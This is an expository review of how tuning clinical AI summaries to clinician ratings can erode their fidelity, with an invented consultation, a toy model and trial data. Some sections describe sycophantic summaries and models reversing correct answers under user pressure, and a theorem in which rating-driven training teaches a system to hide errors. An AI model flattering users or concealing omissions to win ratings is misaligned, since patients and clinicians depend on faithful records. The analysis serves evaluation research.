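# Tuning clinical AI summaries to clinician preference, and what it does to their fidelity

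## What clinical AI summaries are and where clinician preference shapes them

A clinical AI summary is a draft medical document that a language model writes from a longer source, either the conversation in a consultation or the patient's existing record. A clinician is supposed to read, correct and sign the draft, which then joins the record that other people rely on. Vendors sell these tools mainly as a way to reduce paperwork. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) cites an estimate that US clinicians spend nearly two hours on documentation for every hour of direct clinical time.

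Vendors ask clinicians which drafts they like, watch what they change, and adjust the software accordingly. This can make drafts more useful as well as more pleasing, but a draft that clinicians like better may also leave out a fact or an expression of uncertainty that a later reader needs.

### Three products and their readers

The best-known product is the ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Usually, a speech-recognition system transcribes the audio, and a second system turns the transcript into a note. *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*, by Oberst, Liang and Lipton, describes this process for the scribe sold by their company, Abridge. The clinician who saw the patient reads the note first, followed by colleagues who take over the patient's care, billing staff, and often the patient. They use it to decide whether to continue a treatment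 and to see what the first clinician has already ruled out and what still needs checking.

A chart summary condenses a patient's existing record, which may run to hundreds of notes, letters and test results if the illness has been long. The reader is typically a clinician who is about to meet an unfamiliar patient and will rely partly on the summary to choose questions, tests and drugs. *Patient Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an expert panel report from the IHI Lucian Leape Institute, lists patient history summaries among the main documentation uses of generative AI, along with medication reconciliation, which means checking a patient's drug lists against one another.

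Hospitals produce the third kind. A hospital-course summary tells what happened during a stay, and a discharge summary adds the diagnoses, medications and follow-up instructions. The family doctor, the nursing home or the patient then has to work out which drugs to stop, which test results are still outstanding and when to repeat a scan. Because these readers were not on the ward, they may have no reason to look for a fact that is missing from the summary.

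All three products are in ordinary use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of US physicians said they used AI for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, 28% for chart summaries (up from 12% in 2024), and 30% for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. These figures are self-reported, and the survey's categories only roughly match the three products. They are still a better guide to the use of these products than the headline figure of 81%, which covers any awareness or use of AI.

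### Fidelity and the ways to lose it

Fidelity is how far a summary keeps the clinically important content of its source, adds nothing false, and keeps the stated degree of certainty. A summary can lose it through:

- **Omission:** a clinically relevant fact established in the source is missing from the summary.
- **Hallucination:** the summary contains a statement that the source does not support.
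- **Certainty shift:** the text becomes more or less sure than the source was, as when "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia".

Audits of scribes often sort errors differently. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher playing the patient and a medical resident playing the physician read them aloud to two commercial scribes. The residents looked for errors in the 44 resulting drafts, and two reviewers put each error into one of four classes.

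| Class | Definition | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The draft leaves out key information | The ear examination does not state which ear |
| Addition | The draft adds inappropriate or irrelevant information | The history mentions a drug for flare-ups, though the patient had not referred to any recent ones |
| Wrong output | The draft gives an incorrect response | The note links the contrast agent to the wrong test |
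| Irrelevant or misplaced text | The text is technically correct but does not suit the clinical context | The note dwells on steroid injections that did not matter |

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three deployed scribes, traces this scheme to a patient-safety classification for generative AI in general, which may explain why it fits scribe errors awkwardly. The scheme splits hallucinations between "addition" and "wrong output", and "addition" also includes material that is true but irrelevant. Certainty shift has no class of its own. A reviewer who noticed that "possible" had disappeared could record it as a wrong output or an omission, so a count by these four classes cannot show how often a scribe changes the degree of certainty.

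Omission is a harder problem because a summary has to leave things out. A twenty-minute consultation can run to about three thousand words, most of which nobody will need again. Keeping too much also does harm. Leung, Coristine and Benis (2025) warn in *AI Scribes in Health Care* that scribes may add to "note bloat", the overlong documentation that copying and pasting in electronic records has already produced. Transcription can aim to match what people said, but the review *For the record* points out that writing the note requires judgment about what is relevant and what is safe to leave out.

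A missing fact is an error only if it is clinically important, and somebody has to decide what is important. Biro and colleagues included that decision in their definition with the words "key information". Fox and colleagues made it a separate step. A language model searched 565 notes and proposed 13,678 candidate errors of all kinds, then filtered them for importance, which left 5,898. A panel of models then tested whether those were real. A stricter or looser filter would have changed how many candidates reached the panel.

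Hallucinations also come in degrees, though they seem easier to judge because a checker can compare each statement with the source. Abridge grades the claims in its notes on a scale that runs from directly supported, through reasonable and questionable inference, to unmentioned in the transcript or contradicted by it. A second scale grades how serious an unsupported claim is. Both scales apply only to claims in the note, so neither covers omissions.

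### An invented consultation and two versions of its note

In an invented consultation, a 58-year-old woman sees her family doctor about a cough and fever that began five days ago. She complains about the parking, says that a colleague at work has been coughing too, and mentions that penicillin once made her face swell, which she has never told the practice. The doctor hears crackles at the base of her right lung, tells her that this is possibly pneumonia but could still be bronchitis, orders a chest X-ray, and prescribes doxycycline, an antibiotic unrelated to penicillin. The doctor also tells her to call if she still has a fever in three days, and to go to the emergency department if she becomes short of breath.

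The smooth version:

> 58-year-old woman with five days of cough and fever. Crackles at right lung base. Assessment: pneumonia. Plan: doxycycline, chest X-ray, follow up as needed.

The complete version:

> 58-year-old woman with five days of cough and fever. Penicillin allergy (facial swelling), newly reported today. Crackles at right lung base. Assessment: possible pneumonia; bronchitis not excluded. Plan: doxycycline, chest X-ray. Call if still feverish after three days; emergency department if short of breath.

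The smooth note omits the allergy. It also presents a possible diagnosis as settled, which is a certainty shift, and replaces two instructions that had a trigger and an action with "follow up as needed", which has neither. But the consultation supports every statement in the note except the diagnosis, so a line-by-line check would find little to flag.

Suppose the patient returns a week later, still coughing, and sees a different doctor who has only the smooth note. This doctor could prescribe amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, and might not reconsider whether the patient ever had pneumonia. The allergy's absence from the note would matter much less if the practice had already entered it in her allergy list.

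Neither version mentions the parking or the coughing colleague. Omitting the parking doesn't matter, but two careful reviewers could disagree about omitting the colleague, since contact with a sick person sometimes bears on a diagnosis. Auditors would then have to choose between the reviewers' judgments.

The doctor who signs the note ten minutes after the visit may find the smooth version adequate, because they still remember what it leaves out. The vendor receives that doctor's rating. The second doctor, who needed to know about the allergy, normally doesn't rate the draft.

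### Where clinician preference enters

Clinician preference here means what clinicians show they like through ratings, choices between drafts, edits, continued use or purchase. Preference tuning means adjusting a model, prompt or template to produce summaries that clinicians like more by these measures. Preference can shape summaries through the general training of the underlying model, fine-tuning on clinicians' notes, choices between drafts, edits and ratings, templates and style settings, and surveys and purchasing. Some of these routes are much better documented publicly than others.

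Many scribes run at least partly on general-purpose language models. Abridge, for example, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for note generation before the model's release, according to Asawa, Sanders and Gupta in *Early Access Impact Results from OpenAI's GPT-5.5*. Developers commonly train such models on people's choices between answers, often using a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which output people will prefer. Most of those choices have nothing to do with clinical notes, so a scribe's output can reflect preferences that no clinician expressed. Outsiders often cannot tell which model a scribe uses. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version identifier for any of the three scribes they audited.

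**Fine-tuning on clinicians' notes.** A model trained further on notes that clinicians wrote or corrected tends to reproduce their habits, including what they leave out. Asawa and colleagues write that Abridge trains models for many of its features on proprietary data. The contents of such data are mostly not public. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, a viewpoint by Biro, Pines and colleagues with two co-authors from the scribe vendor Suki, reports that transparency varies widely across developers. Vendors often disclose only part of the training-data information a hospital would need to judge whether a model suits its patients.

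The fullest vendor account of training directly on clinicians' preferences is about a clinical search tool, not a summarizer. In *Fine-tuning a clinical AI model to frontier parity*, Kelly (2026) describes how the company Heidi built the model behind this tool, Evidence. Clinicians saw two answers to the same question, without knowing which model had written which, and picked the better one. Heidi trained its model first on answers that clinicians had preferred, then on the model's own best output, and finally on the pairs of winning and losing answers. An illustration in the post shows a clinician choosing a direct, sourced answer about antibiotics over a hedged one, but this is a single example in a company blog, and a direct answer may well be right for a search tool. Kelly also writes that Heidi runs a separate safety check because preference voting lets through errors such as hallucinations.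 The post mentions that Heidi has fine-tuned summarization models too but does not describe how, so it does not show whether Heidi's scribe learned from clinicians' choices in the same way.

**Choices between drafts.** AI scribe vendors document using such choices to decide which version to release. Oberst and colleagues write that before Abridge deploys a new model, it shows licensed clinicians a note from the current system beside one from the candidate, without saying which system wrote each, and runs a statistical test that can stop the trial once the result is clear. Nabla's *Raising the bar for AI-powered clinical documentation* describes a similar comparison before each major release, with expert medical scribes as the judges. Preference can shape a product this way even if no model trains on the results, because the winning versions are released to customers.

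Once an AI scribe is in use, clinicians' edits and ratings could help evaluate or train it. Oberst and colleagues collect comments, ratings of one to five stars, and the edits clinicians make before signing. They call the edits "a rich signal for modeling purposes", which suggests training on them, but they don't describe doing so. In a newer account, Abridge treats edits as implicit feedback for evaluation and does not mention training on them. Abridge also uses LLM judges, which are language models that grade or flag errors in another model's summary, and validates them against clinicians' annotations, so the automated checks also reflect clinicians' standards.

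*From Feedback to Checklists* (Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how user feedback can be turned into a quality standard. It draws on comments and star ratings from about 22,000 encounters recorded by Abridge's scribe. A language model turned batches of comments into yes-or-no questions about the assessment and plan, the part of a note that gives the diagnosis and what to do about it. The researchers then removed duplicates and any question that a model could not reliably enforce, and kept 25 that together covered nearly all the feedback. The 25 questions correctly predicted star ratings 70% of the time, against 62% for a ten-question checklist written without feedback. This was offline research, and the paper does not report using the checklist to train a scribe. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist can cover only what users' comments contain, so it cannot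 cover a loss that nobody notices.

**Templates and style settings** are the most visible way clinician preference shapes summaries, since clinicians operate some of the controls themselves. Oberst and colleagues note that one clinician wants a detail in the history and another wants it in the plan. Abridge's *Innovation at the Speed of Trust* (2026) announces "clinician-aligned" model updates for particular specialties, and Troup and Asawa's *From Ambient AI to Clinician-Directed Intelligence* (2026) describes letting clinicians edit the prompts behind their notes. Moving a fact from one section to another doesn't reduce fidelity, but making a note shorter means leaving something out, and the setting alone doesn't determine what.

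**Surveys and purchasing.** Leung and colleagues report that studies of scribes commonly measure usability and burnout, along with note quality on scales such as the PDQI-9, a nine-item rating scale for clinical notes. Clinicians' opinions also influence purchasing. Abridge has published a customer's account of a four-month comparison of three vendors, which involved more than 25 physicians as well as existing users. Performance data and clinicians' feedback both informed the choice. Because Abridge won the comparison and published the account, the account is better evidence that feedback counts in purchasing than that the best product won. Most physicians want a say in adopting AI. In the American Medical Association survey, 55% wanted to be consulted about adopting it in their practice and another 30% wanted to be responsible for it.

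According to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, by June 2025, 62.6% of the US hospitals that use Epic, the country's largest supplier of electronic records, belonged to a health system that had installed or was installing an ambient tool, and three products made up more than 80% of the installations. If the vendor of one of these products changes what its notes leave out because its reviewers liked the result, the change can reach patients in hundreds of hospitals whose own clinicians never compared the two versions.

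## The case that pleasing clinicians makes summaries less faithful

In January 2024, JAMA published a viewpoint by Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan about language models that summarize patient records. They noted that many summaries of the same chart can all be accurate, and that doctors may act differently depending on which one they read. Differences in length, organization and tone could "nudge clinician interpretations and subsequent decisions", as quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024).

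### Sycophantic summaries

Goodman and her colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on a small set of de-identified documents. EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* reports that identical prompts on identical discharge documents produced summaries that listed different conditions and stressed different parts of the history. The researchers also asked for summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions, mentioning a possible heart attack in one prompt and possible pneumonia in another. The summaries again differed in clinically important ways. Their viewpoint calls this sycophancy, meaning that a model tailors its response to what the user seems to expect. McDonald (2024), in *Say hello to sycophantic summaries and AI hallucinations*, relays their comparison of such a model to an eager personal assistant who fits every answer to the boss's expectations.

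The concern is confirmation bias. If a doctor's prompt mentions a suspicion of pneumonia, the summary stresses whatever fits pneumonia. The doctor may then think the chart independently supports the suspicion, even though the prompt caused that emphasis.

Some tailoring is useful. A summary for a doctor who suspects a heart attack should list an old ECG ahead of knee surgery. But the summary becomes less faithful when it leaves out evidence against that diagnosis, such as an earlier admission in which the same chest pain turned out to be acid reflux. A small demonstration with one model cannot show how often that happens.

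The viewpoint also warns that small errors can have large effects. One chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and GPT-4's summary added "fever". The three symptoms together are typical of pneumonia, so the hallucinated word could lead a doctor to a diagnosis they would not otherwise have made. A simple count of errors would give it no more weight than a harmless slip.

The University of Maryland School of Medicine, where Goodman and Morgan work, said they complained that no comprehensive standards exist for these summaries beyond a general agreement that they should be "consistently accurate and concise". A sycophantic summary can meet that description, so Goodman and colleagues asked for standards that include stress tests for sycophancy and for small, clinically important errors, and for clinical testing before the tools become widely available. They also wanted the FDA, which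 regulates medical devices in the US, to state that some prompts turn a summarizer into a device. Their example was a request to summarize the history relevant to a patient's risk of heart failure, which comes close to asking for a risk assessment.

The sycophancy in their demonstration arises when a doctor writes a prompt. Preference tuning could have a similar effect on every doctor's summaries, whatever the prompt, but evidence about the effect of prompts doesn't establish that tuning does this.

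Most later research on medical sycophancy concerns answers to questions, and its rates may not carry over to summaries. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, for example, tested how models responded when users confidently pushed wrong readings of medical images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed a correct answer in 46% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%, and a user who posed as a senior physician was the most effective trigger. Both models are now old. A summarizer also has the source in its prompt, which may protect it. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), removing the verified answer from the prompt raised the odds of sycophancy 2.3-fold in longer conversations and 4.9-fold in single exchanges. But a chart is a much messier safeguard than a verified answer. The agents in *Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record* read real charts to judge whether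 doctors had ordered blood cultures appropriately, and they tended to side with the care team even when the prompt was neutral.

The claim that a summary can change decisions has better support. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 agents act out 100 written cases as conversations between doctor and patient, then had GPT-4 summarize the patient's answers. They recruited 36 medical students to decide whether patients could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed tests and referrals. Readers of the summaries recommended managing at home more often, and tests and referrals less often, than readers of the original cases. They also agreed with one another less. The conversations may have lost facts before GPT-4 summarized them, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of framing from that of missing content.

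### What scribe studies measure

In the editorial *AI Scribes: Are We Measuring What Matters?*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) make a related complaint about the evidence. Studies report that scribes save documentation time, that clinicians feel less burdened, and that the notes are often of reasonable quality. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro write that the safety of scribes is still an open question, because answering it would require comparing clinical outcomes with those of other ways of taking notes. They want researchers to look for errors such as the omission of clinically significant details "in the pursuit of conciseness".

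The editorial also questions whether the finished note is the only thing worth evaluating. Doctors decide what matters and test explanations as they write a note, and may reason differently when software writes it. The editorial cites a study in which experts rated most AI drafts positively but judged that about one in six preanesthetic assessments would negatively affect clinical decisions, a minority that an average rating would hide.

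In their editorial, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro partly blame commercial incentives. Many scribes fall outside medical device rules, so nobody requires their vendors to evaluate safety, and vendors gain little from publishing safety data. But they accept that burnout and overload also cause errors, and ask researchers to weigh the new risks from scribes against those errors.

A 2026 review by Kerimoğlu, Notermans and colleagues supports the complaint about measurement. According to *Digital scribe validation remains at an early stage*, the review covered 16 evaluations of scribes, four of them in real clinical settings. None used an established validation framework or included the patient's perspective.

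### The argument in five premises

Poor measurement alone would leave people ignorant of how faithful summaries are. To conclude that pleasing clinicians makes summaries *less* faithful, one has to add the vendor's tuning. The argument then runs:

1. Raters see the summary more than its source.
2. A missing fact leaves nothing in the text to notice.
3. Smooth, definite prose earns good ratings.
4. Optimization follows the ratings.
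5. The clinician who signs the draft is the same kind of reader as the raters.

If all five hold, tuning will tend to remove facts and hedges that readers don't miss, including some that patients need, and requiring a clinician to sign the summary won't restore them.

How much of the source raters see depends on the product. A doctor who rates a scribe's note still remembers the visit, while an outside reviewer comparing two drafts has to read the transcript. A rater of a chart summary has probably not read the whole record, because the summary is meant to make that unnecessary. The premise that raters see little of the source is therefore most plausible for chart and hospital summaries.

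The claim that omissions are hard to notice is well supported for machine readers. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), which proposes a way to detect omissions, observes that an omitted fact "leaves no output span to verify". In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built pairs of notes that differed by one error and checked whether LLM judges scored the flawed note lower. Eight judge designs did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission (ties counted as half, and guessing would score 50%). Detection improved when the researchers had the model list the facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. That fits their explanation that asking whether anything is missing gives a judge nothing to check. Fox and colleagues work for a company that sells AI evaluation, so they have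 an interest in both the problem and the remedy.

People may differ from machines here. Fox and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Biro's group with AI-drafted messages to patients, in which physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of planted omissions and about the same share of objective errors. In a pilot of AI discharge summaries that TechTarget describes, omissions were frequent and some concerned diagnostic uncertainty, but the researchers considered them identifiable during physician review. It is therefore doubtful that human readers find omissions especially hard to notice, as the argument usually assumes. The argument can still hold if physicians overlook most errors of both kinds, because omissions also shorten the text, which readers may reward.

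*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that people who compare answers from general-purpose models penalize admissions of uncertainty, so training on their choices rewards confidence. The argument is philosophical, and most of the choices it discusses are not medical. Clinical rating studies are mixed. The review *For the record* notes that reviewers often prefer AI notes, even though such notes can contain omissions serious enough to change a patient's management. JUCM's *Will AI Discharge Summaries Help To Reduce Burnout?* reports that physicians found no significant difference in overall quality between AI and human discharge narratives, although the AI ones were less comprehensive and had more errors. Other ratings suggest that at least some raters notice missing content. An evaluation in the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians*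 (2026) found that AI scribes did especially badly on thoroughness. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, clinicians rated the notes somewhat lower for thoroughness and accuracy than for comprehensibility.

The step from ratings to the system's behavior has a mathematical treatment. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze training on comparisons by people who see only part of what happened. In their model, a rater sees an observation, forms a belief about the events behind it, and tends to choose whichever option looks better under that belief. Training then maximizes how good the outcome *looks* to the rater, on average, and not how good it is. They prove that if the resulting system falls short of the best possible one, it shows at least one of two faults:

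- **Deceptive inflation:** raters overestimate its results more than they would overestimate those of the best system.
- **Overjustification:** it gives up real value in order to make a good impression.

Their example of deceptive inflation is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. If users take a log without errors as a good sign, the assistant learns during training to hide the error messages. "Deceptive" here does not imply that the assistant intends to deceive.

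This pattern applies to clinical notes if we treat the consultation as the hidden events and the note as what the rater sees. In the invented consultation about a cough and fever, the smooth note left out the patient's penicillin allergy, so it looked the same as a note for a patient without one. A rater who takes the silence to mean "no allergy" would not penalize the omission, but one who takes it to mean "nobody recorded allergies" would mark the note down. Whether tuning encourages or discourages such omissions therefore depends on how raters interpret silence, as well as on what they can see. Overjustification would produce the opposite kind of bad note, padded with detail to look thorough and slower for the next reader to get through.

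Applying the theorem to notes is an inference. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a rater who follows a simple rule of choice, and real vendors run other checks besides ratings. Only training experiments can show how large the effect is in actual summarizers. The market can also push vendors to please clinicians, even if no model is trained on clinicians' ratings. The American Bazaar's opinion piece *The ambient AI scribe illusion* (2026) asserts that many healthcare organizations choose scribes mainly on physician satisfaction surveys, not rigorous evaluations of accuracy. If so, a vendor gains little by improving fidelity in ways physicians cannot see.

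The last step is the clinician's signature. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, a reply to Coiera and Fraile-Navarro, argue that clinician review is necessary but cannot catch every flaw, again because notes do not show what they omit. They worry most about what happens after signing, because later notes, referrals, billing codes and other AI tools all draw on the signed note. If it omits a patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may never learn that the patient mentioned it.

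Some clinicians actively check summaries before signing them. Most of the family doctors interviewed for *Ambient scribe in general practice* said they had to review and adjust nearly every summary, and several had noticed that essential information or risk factors were sometimes missing. Their edits are good evidence that clinicians catch some omissions, but not of how many they miss.

This argument depends more on how similar the clinicians who sign summaries are to those who rate them than on how diligent the signers are. If both groups overlook the same kinds of fact, ratings will steer the system toward the omissions that signers are least likely to correct. A signer who checked for different things than the raters do would be a much better safeguard, even if no more careful.

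### A simple model of when a fact disappears

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Leaving a fact out of a summary improves readability by *b* and causes clinical harm *h*, measured on the same scale. The rater always notices the better readability but notices the omission only with probability *d*, so the omission changes the rating by *b* − *d* × *h* on average. A system driven by preference therefore drops the fact when *b* is greater than *d* × *h*, while a faithful system drops it only when *b* is greater than *h*.

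A faithful system keeps the penicillin allergy in the note because *h* = 10 exceeds *b* = 1. If the rater has only a 5% chance of noticing that the allergy is missing, the expected penalty for omitting it is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. This is less than 1, so the preference-driven system drops the allergy, which raises the average rating by 0.5 but lowers the note's true value by 9. At a 20% chance of noticing, the expected penalty is 2 and the system keeps the allergy. The system starts keeping it when the chance of noticing, *d*, passes *b*/*h*, which is 10% here.

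The same rule shows which facts are at risk. Preference and fidelity disagree about any fact whose clinical cost lies between *b* and *b*/*d*.

| Chance of noticing (*d*) | Expected penalty for dropping the allergy | Preference-driven system | Range of *h* in which it wrongly drops facts, if *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | Drops it | 1 to 20 |
| 0.2 | 2 | Keeps it | 1 to 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | Keeps it | 1 to 2 |

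Letting raters see the source raises *d*. A rater who sees only the note might have a 5% chance of noticing the gap. If comparing the note with the transcript catches one in six of the gaps the rater would otherwise miss, *d* rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 1/6, or about 0.21, which is enough to keep the allergy in the note. The comparison doesn't have to be very reliable, because the allergy matters much more than the space it takes up.

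Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, give a rough idea of *d* in practice from a preliminary study of 75 reviews by clinicians who had both the summary and its source. The clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions unaided. When software highlighted source sentences that the summary had probably missed, they found 60.3% themselves, and 79.0% when combined with the software's finds. No group worked without the source, so the study did not measure how much having it helped. Someone casually choosing the nicer of two drafts would probably notice fewer omissions than these reviewers did.

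Raising *d* also takes more work when records are long. To keep the expected share of unflagged omissions below 15%, Bedi and colleagues' software had to highlight 29% of the sentences in consultation transcripts. It had to highlight 62% in one set of hospital records and 66% in another, so properly checking a summary of those records starts to resemble reading the chart.

The model leaves out several things, some of which favor fidelity. Most importantly, it assumes that raters like brevity, but some reward thoroughness. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians found more superfluous information in the AI summaries, yet more of them would have accepted those summaries unedited. For raters like these, *b* can be negative, and tuning would then lead summaries to include too much.

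The penalty for a noticed error can also exceed the harm the error would do, because clinicians may stop trusting the summary. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, small perceived inaccuracies led some physicians to disregard whole summaries. If lost trust tripled the penalty for a noticed omission to 30, the system would keep the allergy even at *d* = 0.05, since 0.05 × 30 is 1.5.

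Tuning changes general habits such as length and tone rather than treating each fact separately, so it could remove a fact that most raters would miss or keep one that nobody would. A vendor can also penalize omissions by checking for them automatically, though the LLM judges that did little better than guessing would add almost no penalty.

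## The case that clinician preference is a sound target

The case for clinician preference is that clinicians are the right people to decide what a summary leaves out, because they both write these documents and read each other's. A doctor who has searched a chart for the reason a colleague stopped a blood thinner knows what a discharge summary is for. If a high rating mostly means that a qualified reader would find the summary useful, then tuning toward ratings promotes better care. Defenders can add that short documents are safer to read, that relieving exhausted doctors is valuable in itself, and that the notes doctors write unaided have errors too.

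### Clinicians as judges of what matters

The obvious alternative to asking clinicians is to count how many facts from the source survive in the summary, but a raw count rewards padding. The facts therefore need weights, and language models don't agree on the weights by themselves. Fox and colleagues had two generations of one model family grade the importance of 171 details from consultations. The grades agreed barely better than chance (Cohen's kappa 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A written rubric helped. Its criteria include whether the next clinician would do something different if the note got the detail wrong. With the rubric, two models from different families reached 0.66 on a larger set of details. A clinician from outside the study graded 12 findings blind and matched the existing grade on nine.

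So even automated measures of fidelity depend on clinical judgment to determine what is important. That is a good reason to take clinicians seriously, but a weaker reason to trust star ratings. The rubric covers consequences for the patient, whereas a rating reflects how good the draft seems, which also depends on other things, including billing. An attending physician quoted in *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery* defined a good note as "one that meets billing requirements; no more, no less!" Another described building note templates around rules that seemed arbitrary and hardly clinical. A scribe that learned to satisfy these two doctors would partly be learning the billing rules.

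### Why a shorter document can be safer

*Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* found that clinical notes at one academic medical center became 60% longer between 2009 and 2018. By 2018, in 38 of 46 specialties, more than half the text of the median note was identical to the patient's previous note. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* estimates that a doctor who sees ten patients a day has at least 85 single-spaced pages to review, about half of which duplicates other text in the record word for word. Overworked clinicians may not read records this long and repetitive, and may then miss findings that need follow-up.

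Evidence that length itself harms patients is thinner. The review *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption* cites work linking bloated records to delayed or incorrect decisions. Respondents in *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* said that clinicians may check long notes less carefully and so miss errors. Still, the mechanism is plausible. A fact helps the next reader only if the summary keeps it (probability *k*) and the reader absorbs it (probability *r*, given that it was kept), so the chance that it gets through is *k* × *r*.

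As a hypothetical example, suppose a hurried reader absorbs 60% of the important facts in a long note and 90% of those in a short one. If the long note keeps every important fact, the short note conveys more as long as it keeps over two-thirds of them (0.6 divided by 0.9). If it keeps 95%, the reader absorbs about 86% of the important facts, compared with 60% from the long note. An audit that compared each note with its source would detect only the 5% loss.

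However, *k* differs from fact to fact. It may be low for a fact whose absence raters seldom notice, such as a new allergy, and closer attention from the reader can't make up for that. Concision protects patients when it removes text that the next reader can spare, but a preference for short notes doesn't guarantee that only such text is cut.

The pilot in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* offers some direct support. Physicians who relied on AI summaries of heart-failure patients' records often reviewed the charts more efficiently without losing accuracy. But the content of those summaries was based on a predefined list of items that matter in heart failure, not on readers' preferences.

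It is also unclear whether scribes make notes shorter. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found less copied-forward text in AI-assisted notes from a network of emergency departments, but did not assess accuracy or omissions. TechTarget describes another study that associated scribes with longer notes. The concision argument fits discharge summaries better, because AI-generated ones tend to be more concise than doctors' own.

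### Time and exhaustion

Randomized trials support the claim that scribes relieve clinicians, although the effects are modest. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 outpatient physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla's scribe or usual care for two months. Physicians with Nabla cut their time in notes by 9.5% relative to the control group, and their work exhaustion fell by 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 4, though that fall could be due to chance. Physicians with DAX showed no significant change in time in notes, but their work exhaustion fell by 0.32 points.

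In a University of Wisconsin trial, 66 practitioners used an ambient AI scribe in randomly assigned sequences over 24 weeks. A combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Practitioners also spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes. Work outside office hours fell by half an hour a day, but that result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the top 3% of daily observations. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) states that the vendor did not fund the trial.

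In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 volunteers try two products in turn. Burnout fell with both, and clinicians were clearly more satisfied with one of them, but the researchers found no meaningful difference in after-hours work. The outcomes were satisfaction, burnout and efficiency, so a hospital that bought the preferred scribe on this evidence would not know whether it kept more of the consultation than the other.

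Results in routine use look similar. Mass General Brigham reports modest savings in documentation time across five hospitals. However, the meta-analysis *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* describes the evidence on scribes as limited, partly because the prediction intervals for burnout, which show where a new study's result would probably fall, include the possibility of no effect.

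These benefits are a reason to use scribes, but they support tuning scribes toward clinician preference only if the version clinicians prefer also relieves them more. Some of that relief may come from having less to check. A draft that marks three uncertain points for the doctor to confirm takes more work than one that presents them as settled. Overload also causes errors, so a hospital could reasonably accept a slightly less complete draft in exchange for a more alert doctor. The trials' results on time and burnout don't show whether that trade is worthwhile.

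### AI summaries beside human ones

In an early comparison, Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples of good summaries, then had ten physicians compare its output blind with summaries by medical experts (*Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, 2023; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024). The physicians preferred the model's summaries in 36% of cases and the experts' in 19%, and found them equivalent in 45%. They also rated the model's summaries more complete, although these were no longer than the experts'. The model hallucinated in 5% of samples and the experts in 12%. In a separate safety analysis, the likelihood of possible harm was 12% for the model's summaries and 14% for the experts'.

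These texts were very short, though: the conclusion of a radiology report, a patient's question in 15 words or fewer, or a list of three to seven medical problems. The researchers left consultations out of the physicians' comparison because reading so many long transcripts would have been unwieldy. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* cautions that the result may not apply to discharge reports. The result is even weaker evidence about visit notes.

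In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested a harder task. They had GPT-4 Turbo write the narrative part of the discharge summary for each of 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco, using the notes from the stay. The stays lasted three to six days. Twenty-two attending physicians then rated the AI's version and the original doctor's, again without knowing which was which. Eight were the kind of doctor who receives these summaries, three in primary care and five in nursing facilities. The other 14 were hospitalists (doctors who specialize in hospital care), who also checked both versions against the full notes and scored the potential for harm.

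| Average | AI | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Concision (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Omissions per narrative | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies per narrative | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations per narrative | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Potential harm per error (0 to 7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Potential harm of the whole narrative (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

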